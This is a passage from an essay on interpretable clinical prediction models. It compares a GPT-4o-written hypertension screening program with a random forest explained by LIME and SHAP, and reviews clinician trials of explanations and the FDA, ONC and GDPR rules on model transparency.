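The percentage difference between a threshold and its guideline value is a poor guide to medical importance. The oxygen threshold counts as fairly close, but it would not flag a patient with an oxygen saturation of 80%, which is dangerously low. The guideline values also depend partly on the researchers' choices. They compared creatinine with 1.2 mg/dL in one intensive care database and 1.5 in the other. Had they used 1.5 for both, eight thresholds would have been within 20%. For waist size, American guidelines commonly use 88 cm for women and 102 cm for men, so the 92.7 cm threshold may be a blend of the two.

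A learned threshold can be far from the guideline's because it serves a different purpose. In MIMIC-IV, the guideline's lactate threshold catches 77% of high-risk patients and correctly leaves out 82% of the others. The learned threshold catches only 18% of high-risk patients but leaves out 98% of the others, which might suit an alarm for the most extreme cases. The learned triglyceride threshold has no comparable use because it labels nearly everyone high-risk, and the researchers advise rejecting it.

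A comparison like this finds thresholds that need an explanation. To check whether a threshold is right, researchers need results for patients on either side of it, using a label that wasn't calculated from the same measurements.

### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The model learned a blood pressure threshold of 69.9, below which patients had higher risk scores. The researchers suggest that this threshold could reflect a "slightly conservative hemodynamic goal", meaning a target for treatment. But the higher scores don't show whether raising a patient's pressure from 65 to 70 would help, and the drugs that raise it have risks of their own. The researchers say elsewhere in the paper that agreement with guidelines doesn't establish causes, so people can mistake a prediction for a treatment target even when they know the difference.

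A predictive rule can even point the wrong way. Suppose doctors give a fourth blood pressure drug mostly to patients with severe hypertension, and the drug works:

| Patients | With the fourth drug | Pressure still high | Without it | Pressure still high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe hypertension | 800 | 45% | 200 | 60% |
| Mild hypertension | 200 | 15% | 800 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 39% | 1,000 | 28% |

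The drug helps in both groups, but patients who take it do worse overall because most of them were sicker to begin with. A program with no input for severity will learn to add points for the drug. This predicts outcomes well, but stopping the drug would make patients worse. The asthma rule had the opposite problem, because good treatment made a dangerous condition look safe.

Some rules are too odd for anyone to mistake for causal claims. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model whose predictors included sinusitis, accidental injury and colon cancer screening, which were signs that a patient used a lot of health care. The mistake is more likely with rules that sound medical. "If systolic pressure is above 140, add 0.12" looks much like a guideline, and guidelines tell doctors what to treat. Readable code may therefore invite a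 causal reading more than a bare score does.

The code can't show whether the drug is harmful, because it would be the same either way. The best evidence is a randomized trial of the drug. Without one, researchers need data on why each patient was treated, and even then they may miss some of the reasons.

### Change over time

A correct program can also become outdated. The hypertension program counts a systolic reading of 140 or above as high, but American guidelines have since lowered the threshold to 130. The study's records used ICD-9 diagnosis codes, which American hospitals have since replaced, so a hospital would need a new list of codes for low potassium before it could run the program.

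The meaning of an input can change even when its name stays the same. A program with the rule "estimated GFR below 60" would have started classifying some Black patients differently when its laboratory adopted the 2021 equation, even though nobody had edited the code.

The program could also keep flagging patients after it has helped doctors find and treat their primary aldosteronism. It has no input for whether a patient has already been tested for the disease, and its counts never fall.

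Only new chart reviews can show whether the rules are still accurate. If about 70% of flagged patients have the condition, physicians can estimate that share to within 10 percentage points by reading about 80 flagged charts. Finding missed cases takes far more work. At that precision, with a recall of 62% and a prevalence of 7.5%, only about 3% of unflagged patients have the condition, so physicians would have to read about 1,000 unflagged charts to find 30 missed cases.

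### How far the evidence goes

Evidence for a clinical program usually builds up in four steps:

| Step | What happens | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Developers run the program on held-out patients from the same source | Rules that fit only the training patients |
| External validation | Researchers run the unchanged program on patients from another place or period | Rules that depend on local habits, codes or patients |
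| Silent trial | The program runs on live records, but doctors don't see its outputs | Missing or late data, and too many flags |
| Impact trial | Doctors see the outputs for some patients, ideally chosen at random | Flags that doctors ignore or that don't help patients |

*Auditable Unit‑Aware Thresholds in Symbolic Regression via Logistic‑Gated Operators* calls eICU an external validation cohort, but it reports new formulas with new thresholds for those patients. This tests whether the method works elsewhere, but a hospital wants to know whether a particular program works elsewhere unchanged.

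The hypertension program has passed an internal test on 300 patients from the same health system as the training patients. Aldeia and colleagues leave testing in live clinical settings to future work. Xu and colleagues also tested their programs on existing data sets, and they simulated the change in sepsis criteria.

In AgentScore, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues trained a checklist on cystic fibrosis patients in Britain and tested it on patients in Canada, where it ranked them better than common criteria for lung transplants. A second checklist, for deaths in intensive care, did better than the established scores SOFA and SAPS-I at another institution. The researchers let the older scores use a cutoff chosen on the same training data, which made the comparison fairer. But these scores date from 1996 and 1984, and the results are AUROCs, so they don't show whether the checklists' cutoffs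 work equally well in the new places.

They also asked 18 clinicians from six countries to compare four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk, an older method. The clinicians were told to assume that both versions were equally accurate, and they preferred to deploy the AgentScore version in 81% of the comparisons. Nobody used either version on a patient. The 81% is based on 72 judgments from only 18 people, so if the reported significance tests treat every judgment as independent, they make the result look more certain than it is.

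The closest prospective result for the hypertension program comes from pilot work on the screening it is meant to support. In that work, published in 2025 by Passman and colleagues and cited by Aldeia and colleagues, prompting doctors raised the share of eligible patients tested for primary aldosteronism from 2% to at least 16%. At those rates, doctors would test at least 160 of every 1,000 eligible patients instead of 20. If a fifth of those tested had the disease, doctors would find at least 32 cases instead of 4.

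That is a large gain, but 84% of eligible patients could still go untested. At that rate, a better program would help less than getting doctors to act on the flags they already receive. An impact trial of the hypertension program should therefore record tests, diagnoses and later blood pressure, and compare the program with a simple prompt based on the two-condition rule in GPT-4o's first draft.

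## Comparing it with a black-box model and its explanations

A hospital planning such a trial might also want to include the random forest, since it ranked patients slightly better than GPT-4o's program. The hospital could still explain the forest's scores with a post-hoc method such as LIME or SHAP, which would list the features that most influenced each patient's score. Whether such a list can replace readable code depends on how these methods produce it.

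### LIME: a simple model fitted near one patient

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A black-box model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply around one patient. LIME looks for a short weighted sum that imitates the model there:

1. Make many altered copies of the patient's record, each with some of the facts switched off.
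2. Run the black-box model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the patient.
4. Fit a linear model to the black-box model's outputs, using these weights and only a few of the facts.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model g that minimizes

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model, π is the weighting by resemblance, L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In 2016, explaining one output of a 1,000-tree forest using 5,000 altered copies took less than three seconds on a laptop.

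Two steps of the hypertension program make a good test, because anyone can check the answer against the code. Suppose a patient gets 0.31 points for high readings on three drugs, and the potassium step then multiplies the score by 0.45. Only four versions of this record are possible:

| High readings on three drugs | Potassium step | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.31 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
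| Yes | Yes | 0.1395 |

If all four versions count equally, the best linear model assigns +0.225 to the readings and −0.085 to the potassium step. Adding the model's constant gives the patient an estimated score of 0.18, when the real score is 0.14. If each change to the record halves a version's weight, the values become +0.196 and −0.114, and the estimate improves to 0.16. The patient and the program are the same in both cases, and only the user's choice of how quickly the weights fall differs.

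### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all describe an output as a baseline plus a credit for each feature. They set three requirements for the credits. The baseline and the credits must add up to the model's actual output, and a missing feature must get no credit. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's credit must not fall.

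Only one way of assigning credits meets all three. It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when feature i is added to S. The credit for feature i is therefore the average change in output from adding it, over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

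With two conditions there are only two orders. Against a baseline in which neither condition is present, the calculation looks like this:

| Order | Change from the high readings | Change from the potassium step |
|---|---|---|
| Readings first | +0.31 | −0.1705 |
| Potassium first | +0.1395 | 0 |
| Average | +0.225 | −0.085 |

The credits add up to the correct score, 0.1395, but they don't show that the potassium step is a multiplication. A program that instead added 0.225 for the readings and subtracted 0.085 for potassium would produce the same credits for this patient. For a patient with the potassium step and no high readings, however, that program would give a score of −0.085, while the original would give 0.

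This can mislead a doctor about what would change the result. The invented patient from the first section scores 0.33, but would have scored 0.73 without the potassium step, so the step removes 0.40 points. If the baseline is a patient who meets none of the conditions, SHAP gives the step a credit of only −0.20 and assigns the other half of the reduction to the conditions whose points the step reduced. A doctor relying on the credits would wrongly conclude that she would have scored 0.53 without the step and, at a cutoff of 0.6, still not been flagged.

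The credits also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a patient with the same high readings but no potassium step, the readings in the two-condition example get no credit and the potassium step gets −0.1705. Both sets of credits are correct, but they are measured from different baselines. In practice, the baseline is usually the model's average output over some sample of patients, so a doctor needs to know who was in the sample.

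The credits are also hard to compute for large models. Seven features form 128 sets, which a computer can go through instantly, but 331 features form about 10⁹⁹. SHAP software therefore estimates the credits or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model. One common simplification treats the features as independent, which can lead SHAP to run the forest on an impossible patient, such as one whose systolic pressure averages 160 but who has never had a high reading. The forest's output for that record would then affect a real patient's credits.

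### Five points of comparison

| | Readable program | Black-box model with LIME or SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The code is the calculation | LIME approximates the output; SHAP's credits add up to it but hide how features combine |
| Stability | The same steps every time | Varies with the settings, the baseline and often random sampling |
| Coverage | All patients | Mainly one patient at a time |
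| Correction | Edit a line and test again | Change the data or features and retrain |
| Suitable data | Tables of meaningful features | Tables, images and free text |

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, accept that usually only a complete description of a model can be completely faithful to it. SHAP can still be useful for a readable program, as when Cava Lab used it to find out how many patients the calcium rule affected. But the program already shows how a patient got her score, and SHAP adds nothing to that account.

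Researchers disagree about how stable LIME is. Ribeiro and colleagues call it fairly robust to the randomness of its samples, because it gives little weight to copies unlike the patient. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this randomness creates uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A hospital could settle the matter for its own model by running LIME on the same patient 20 times and checking whether the same features rank highest. A readable program is stable in this sense only once somebody has chosen it, because training again could produce an equally accurate program with different rules (the Rashomon effect).

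Ribeiro and colleagues suggest covering more than one patient by showing users a small set of varied, representative cases. These cases give an impression of the model, but they can't establish a fact about all patients, such as that no patient can score above 0.36 if the hypertension program's potassium step applies to them.

The best example of correcting a model in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, involves online discussion posts. A classifier sorted posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. In a separate experiment, people with no expertise in machine learning used LIME to find words worth removing, and the retrained classifier was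 much better.

Retraining can also replace one fault with another. When the researchers removed the headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters, which wouldn't work on new discussions either. Deleting a line from a readable program leaves the other lines unchanged, although the developer still has to measure the accuracy again.

Post-hoc methods have their clearest advantage with images. A chest X-ray of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels gives a model a million inputs, and no single pixel means anything medically. A rule like "if pixel 412,000 is brighter than 0.6, add 0.1" would be readable but useless as an explanation. LIME divides the image into patches and hides some of them to measure which ones affect the prediction. Other methods produce a heat map that colors the influential areas.

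A system that uses free text can be part readable program and part black box, because a language model can turn the text into features for the program. Furlan (2026) describes such a system for syncope, or fainting, developed with 266 patients from three hospitals. Language models process the emergency records, and a decision tree then separates fainting caused by heart or blood vessel disease from other kinds. The tree's correlation with the correct answers was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A doctor can follow the tree but not how the language models interpret the notes, so a misinterpreted symptom would look like any other input.

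### Three positions on post-hoc explanation

Xu and colleagues agree with followers of Rudin, who want an interpretable model wherever one performs about as well as a black box. They object that LIME and SHAP are sensitive to modeling choices and small changes in the input, and that even a stable explanation isn't necessarily useful in a clinic.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues share this low opinion of post-hoc explanations but draw a different conclusion. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), they argue that such explanations produce "ersatz understanding". The doctor feels better informed after learning a plausible story that may have little to do with how the model works. If the model makes a mistake, the story can make the cause harder to find. They would rather have regulators ask for well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Few doctors know the details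 of the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, but they reasonably trust that other experts have checked those trials. Ghassemi and colleagues also put validation before explanation in a 2021 paper, which Aldeia and colleagues cite on the limits of post-hoc methods.

The criticism by Babic and colleagues mostly does not apply to readable programs. Like Rudin, they accept that an interpretable model is its own explanation, and add that this helps people trace mistakes. They would prefer a less accurate interpretable model for deciding who gets a scarce resource, such as a dialysis machine, because patients are owed a fair procedure that is known in advance. However, they would choose the more accurate black-box model for diagnosing irregular heartbeats.

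Defenders of post-hoc methods mostly have other uses in mind, such as finding flaws in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a data set in which the patient's ID number was strongly associated with the diagnosis. A model that used the ID would do well on held-out patients from the same data set but fail on new ones. This problem is hard to find in the raw data, but obvious once "patient ID" appears at the top of an explanation. The explanation doesn't have to be exact for this, because it only has to make a developer suspicious.

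Researchers can also use SHAP to decide what to study next. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026) applied it to a model of which patients recover from diabetes after weight-loss surgery. Snacking and how often patients ate were among the influential features, though standard scores typically omit them. The researchers warn that the rankings could change with a different sample and describe them as hypotheses. Babic and colleagues oppose requiring explanations before a device can be sold and giving them to doctors as a reason for trust, but they do not object to this use.

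### What the accuracy gap could mean for 1,000 patients

The dispute matters for the hypertension program only if the forest's advantage is large enough to affect patients. The AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.96 don't show this directly, but a rough estimate is possible with four assumptions:

- 75 of every 1,000 patients have resistant hypertension, the rate that La Cava and colleagues assume for primary care.
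- Both models would have the same AUROC in the clinic as on the held-out patients.
- Each model's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for patients with the condition and one for everyone else.
- The hospital can follow up 120 flagged patients per 1,000.

The bell curves are a simplification, but at the test set's prevalence they imply AUPRCs of about 0.86 and 0.91, close to the reported 0.85 and 0.90. The estimate comes out like this:

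| Per 1,000 patients | Hypertension program | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 |
| Flagged with the condition | 57 | 62 |
| Flagged without the condition | 63 | 58 |
| Missed cases | 18 | 13 |

The forest finds five more patients with resistant hypertension. If a fifth of them have primary aldosteronism, one more patient has this treatable disease. If doctors test only 16% of the patients they are prompted to test, as in the pilot work Aldeia and colleagues cite, the forest would lead to about one more diagnosis for every 6,000 patients.

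The gap looks larger if the hospital instead requires the model to find 80% of cases. Both models would then find 60 cases per 1,000 patients, but the program would raise about 81 false alarms and the forest about 47. For a clinic that has to work up every flagged patient, 34 more unnecessary work-ups per 1,000 patients is a substantial burden. All these numbers come from a test set with only 73 cases, so the true gap could be close to zero or considerably wider.

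A follower of Rudin could reasonably call the two models similar based on the first estimate, but would find that harder to defend based on the second. The better argument for the program is that people can delete a doubtful step from it, as with the pneumonia team's asthma rule, but can't do this with the forest.

People who put validation first would take the estimate as a reason to run a trial with both models, and would install whichever led to more correct diagnoses, with no SHAP display. Doctors' behavior could easily decide the result. The program would make up for its five missed cases if doctors tested a little over 17% of the patients it flagged, compared with 16% of those flagged by the forest. Readable steps might raise the testing rate that much, or might not change it at all. The fairness argument could also apply here, because a hospital with only 120 follow-up appointments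 is using the flags to ration them.

A defender of SHAP would ask which features account for the forest's five extra cases. The data include how close each patient lives to the hospital. If SHAP gave that feature large credits for these five patients, the forest might be detecting who uses this hospital, and its advantage could disappear in another city. If SHAP gave the large credits to a laboratory result instead, the developers could try adding a rule about it to the readable program.

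### Trials with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence on whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

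The clinicians first judged two cases without a model, with an average accuracy of 73.0%. They then saw six more with predictions, three from a reasonable model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the model.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasonable model | +2.9 |
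| Reasonable model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps were associated with an improvement of 2.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even an improvement at the top of that range would not have offset the 11-point drop that the model caused.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted areas well outside the lungs that showed signs of age, such as low bone density. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was in the wrong place and then work out that the model was responding to age. A readable rule would have stated the age threshold outright, but some doctors might have accepted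 it because they know that pneumonia is common in old people.

Heat maps may also be an especially weak kind of explanation. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* (2022) reports that seven heat-map methods for chest X-rays did worse than human experts. The failure of heat maps in the Michigan trial is therefore not strong evidence against other kinds of explanation.

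*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the model got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. More trust is good for patients only when the model's output is correct, so the safety results matter more than the trust results.

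Most of the studies are weak. The median number of clinicians was ten, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. The better ones are less encouraging than the totals suggest:

- A model raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant.
- In an emergency department, 45 physicians received predictions with heat maps during their real work and did not change their diagnoses.
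- Among 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and reduced accuracy.

In the neurosurgery study, nearly all the benefit came from the prediction itself. In a trial comparing "AI with explanations" to no AI, this benefit would also count as a benefit of the explanations.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) showed cardiovascular staff three kinds of explanation for predictions from ordinary records: SHAP charts, altered cases that would have changed the result, and if-then rules from a method called Anchors. Staff liked the SHAP charts, although one clinician admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Many said the charts matched their experience, and one was pleased to see a blood marker of heart strain at the top, as expected. Such agreement makes people comfortable with a model, but a faulty model could produce it too, because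 a feature can have a large SHAP value even when the model uses it badly.

The Michigan trial and the imaging review provide little evidence about readable programs. Ud Din and colleagues class only one of the 51 studies as using rule-based explanations, though their list of individual methods includes three. One of the three used both SHAP and a method that produces small decision trees. Clinicians in that study preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, and they followed the model in 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases.

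Rules that explain a black-box model's output are different from rules that produce it. Furlan is closer to the second case, because physicians in that study judged the quality of predictions from a tree they could read. This doesn't show that they diagnosed fainting more accurately with the tree than without it.

Newer trials are testing explanations written by a language model. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) assigned 101 radiologists to receive advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The steps can look much like a readable program, but the radiologist can't run them on another patient to check that they lead to the same answer.

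To test whether readable rules help doctors, researchers could give two groups of doctors the same scores from the hypertension program and show the code to only one group. The patients should include some for whom the program is known to be wrong, such as those whom the potassium step wrongly pushes below the cutoff. Readability helps if the doctors who can see the code catch more of these errors without rejecting more correct scores. None of the trials described here made this comparison.

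### Using SHAP to design a readable model

Developers can also use SHAP while building a readable model and leave it out of the finished product. Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) did this when modelling the risk that someone aged 50 or over will have a fall or a related injury within a year. They had the records of 220,341 people in the Lothian region of Scotland, 3.85% of whom had such a fall or injury.

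The final model is a Cox model, a standard formula for how soon an event is likely to happen:

risk at time t = baseline risk at time t × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. With a weight of 0.69, each one-unit increase in the feature doubles the risk. Anyone can read the weights, but the basic formula assumes that each feature has the same effect at every level and in every patient. Somebody has to decide where to relax that assumption, which is difficult with dozens of features.

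The researchers first trained a random survival forest, a version of the random forest that predicts when events happen. They then used SHAP to find which features the forest hardly used, which had nonlinear effects, and which interacted. Based on these results, they dropped 15 of the 59 candidate features and let the effects of age, frailty, body mass index and neighborhood deprivation follow curves. They let the effect of age vary with frailty, stroke, osteoporosis and the use of loop diuretics.

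They measured the result with the C-index, a version of AUROC for events over time, in which the person who falls sooner should have the higher predicted risk:

| Model | C-index | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cox model, 59 candidate features | 0.715 | 73 |
| The same, redesigned with SHAP | 0.719 | 70 |
| Cox model, all 409 available features | 0.713 | 423 |
| The same, redesigned with SHAP | 0.722 | 129 |

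With 59 candidates, the redesigned model ranks four more pairs in every thousand correctly. This difference is statistically reliable (interval 0.001 to 0.007) but too small for a doctor to notice. The result with all 409 features is more useful, because the redesigned model has less than a third as many parameters. Its predictions are also less exaggerated, with a calibration slope of 0.952 compared with 0.846, where 1 is ideal. However, a model with 423 parameters is easy to improve on, and the researchers tested the falls model only on people from the same region.

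This use of SHAP avoids the main objection to post-hoc explanation. If SHAP gives a misleading account of the forest, the developers may drop a useful feature or add an unnecessary curve, making the Cox model slightly worse, but the Cox model's formula will still show accurately how it calculates risk. With 70 parameters, nobody is likely to work out a patient's risk by hand, so the falls model is transparent but not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

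The same approach could work for resistant hypertension. The developers could use SHAP to find which features the random forest relies on for the cases that GPT-4o's program misses, add rules for one or two of them, and measure the accuracy again on patients whose data were not used to develop either model. Each new rule would still need a medical reason, because a large SHAP value shows only that the forest used the feature.

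## Meeting the legal demands for an explanation

Developers already have legal duties to explain their models, whether or not explanations improve doctors' decisions. The main American and European rules differ in who receives the explanation and what it must cover. It is not clear that publishing the code would satisfy any of them.

### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease can count as a medical device, which may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This guidance is not binding, so developers may satisfy the statute in other ways.

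| Criterion | What it means | Hypertension program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | The software doesn't process scans, or signals and patterns from measuring equipment | Probably meets it |
| 2. Medical information | It works from the kind of information doctors use in patient care | Probably meets it |
| 3. Recommendations to professionals | It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it | Depends on the wording of the alert |
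| 4. Independent review | The professional can check the basis of a recommendation and need not rely mainly on it | Not with the code alone |

The program's main inputs are repeated blood pressure readings, which could be a problem under the rule on signals. FDA (2026) treats hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a pattern, even when the software takes them from the patient's record. Routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't count as a pattern, and the program uses readings of this kind, so it should pass. The same code would probably fail if a hospital fed it hourly readings from a wearable monitor.

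The FDA lists blood pressure results and laboratory values as examples of medical information. It also expects accepted sources, such as guidelines or textbooks, to support the relevance of an input. The screening guidelines provide this support for low potassium. The calcium rule in FEAT's model has no such support, which puts the model at greater risk of falling short of this expectation. In one of the FDA's examples, a cardiovascular risk calculator loses its favorable regulatory treatment if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance.

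Whether the software meets the criterion on recommendations depends on how the hospital uses the score. Software may offer a doctor options, but it may not issue a specific diagnosis or directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. An alert that reads "This patient has resistant hypertension" would be risky, but one that suggests checking whether she takes her pills, measuring her blood pressure at home or testing for primary aldosteronism leaves the choice to the doctor. If the hospital sent the same suggestions to the patient, the software would be a device, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals.

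### What the code leaves out

For independent review, the FDA recommends that developers supply several kinds of information in the software or its labeling. The published code covers only part of it:

| Information | What the code shows | What the developers would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | The name of the condition | That the program helps doctors choose whom to screen, and that it learned from adults with several years of visits |
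| Inputs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Seven feature names | How to count drugs and readings, which codes mean low potassium, and how complete the record must be |
| Method | The whole calculation, in Python | A description in plain language, including that GPT-4o wrote the rules and an optimizer set the numbers |
| Development data | Nothing | Who the patients were and where they received care |
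| Validation and limits | Nothing | Results at the chosen cutoff, and groups for whom they are poor or uncertain |
| Facts about this patient | How to calculate her score | Her values, the steps that applied to her, and any missing data |

The developers could fill some of these gaps from their own paper. Aldeia and colleagues report that their patients had a mean age of 57 and were 61% women, 63% White and 28% Black. From these figures, a doctor in a clinic with many Asian patients could see that the program has been tried on few patients like hers. The validation entry would be harder to complete, because the developers have published no results at a cutoff and no measure of calibration.

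In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its labeling states its purpose, users and patients, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't tell exactly which information it uses, have no details about how the development and validation data differ, and can't see which variables influenced a recommendation. If the code were published in readable form, doctors could largely see how the variables influenced a recommendation and would have a better idea of which information the program uses, but they would still lack those details about the data.

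The FDA applies the same criterion to complex and proprietary software, and it lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. A well-documented random forest could therefore meet the criterion in principle, and even a ten-line program could fail it for lack of documentation. The agency also advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the doctor, so showing all the code beside every alert could be a mistake.

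A better display for the invented patient, at a hospital with a cutoff of 0.3, might look like this:

> This patient may have resistant hypertension, so it may be worth checking adherence or testing for primary aldosteronism. She has had seven high readings while prescribed three drugs and three visits while prescribed four, and her mean pressure is 146 over 78. A low potassium diagnosis and a supplement prescription reduced her score from 0.73 to 0.33. The developers suspect the drop reflects how they sampled patients. Her record does not show whether she takes her pills.

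The program can supply the numbers for an explanation, but people have to write the rest of it. Of the four questions an explanation may answer, the FDA's list mainly covers what the model computed and whether to trust it for this patient. The list includes why each input is relevant, but not a medical reason for each rule. The developers could therefore keep the potassium step and admit that they can't justify it, though a doctor who read that admission might well ask them to delete the step.

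The FDA also wants doctors to know when an input is missing or unexpected, so the display needs to show this. The function can't distinguish a measured value from a filled-in median, so the surrounding software would have to record which values were filled in.

### Urgent decisions, and what changed from 2022

Readable code doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from regulation as a device. The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive task can meet the criterion on independent review, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. It also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which gets worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it consists of three short rules. In screening for primary aldosteronism, the doctor usually has time to read the explanation.

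The criterion on recommendations in the 2022 guidance counted urgency against software. National Law Review reports that in January 2026 the FDA removed most of that language and added urgency to its discussion of independent review, but left at least one old passage in place. According to the guidance's revision history, the January 29 reissue deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. An urgent alarm is a device under either version.

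The other main change is more useful to the hypertension program. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the new guidance more openly permits software that makes a single recommendation. A simple prompt to consider one screening test is easier to defend than it was in 2022, if no other option would be clinically appropriate.

### Model cards in certified record software

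Separate federal rules cover predictive models that come with certified health-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs this voluntary certification program. Its HTI-1 rule gave developers until the end of 2024 to provide a standard set of facts about such models, widely known as a "model card". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these facts as the developer, funding source, output, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language version of them on the screen or through a link.

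Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of a predictive model, which depends on whether the model derives relationships from training data. The tuned hypertension program meets this definition because an optimizer fitted its numbers to patient records. GPT-4o's first draft arguably does not, since it mostly restated the experts' definition from the prompt. The need for a model card therefore depends on where a program's rules came from, even though both programs are short and readable.

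This requirement is about to end. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule known as HTI-5, has a publication date of October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 27, with some parts following on January 1. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule removes the model card and the duties to manage a model's risks and keep its information up to date. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule removes only 14, but ONC kept its plan to drop the model card.

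According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC justified the proposal partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels. ONC's argument is reasonable if the purpose of the cards is to improve bedside decisions, because trials of explanations there have had disappointing results. But a hospital also needs the information in them to decide whether to install a model. It can still demand that information in a purchase contract, and a developer who wants the FDA exemption will have to prepare much of it anyway.

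### A phone contract in Vienna

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that use their data. The leading case on what this phrase means concerns a mobile phone contract.

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had not properly explained its assessment, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the court's decision declined to do so.

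CK went back to court in Vienna, where a court-appointed expert proposed that the company disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information. These disclosures would have come close to publishing the model. The Vienna court asked the European Union's highest court what the GDPR required.

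In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula, such as an algorithm, does not satisfy this right, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The court suggested that, for this type of profiling, it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

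The company can't refuse merely because its formula is a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The maker of a secret ten-line program would have the same duty.

### What the judgment means for a ten-line rule set

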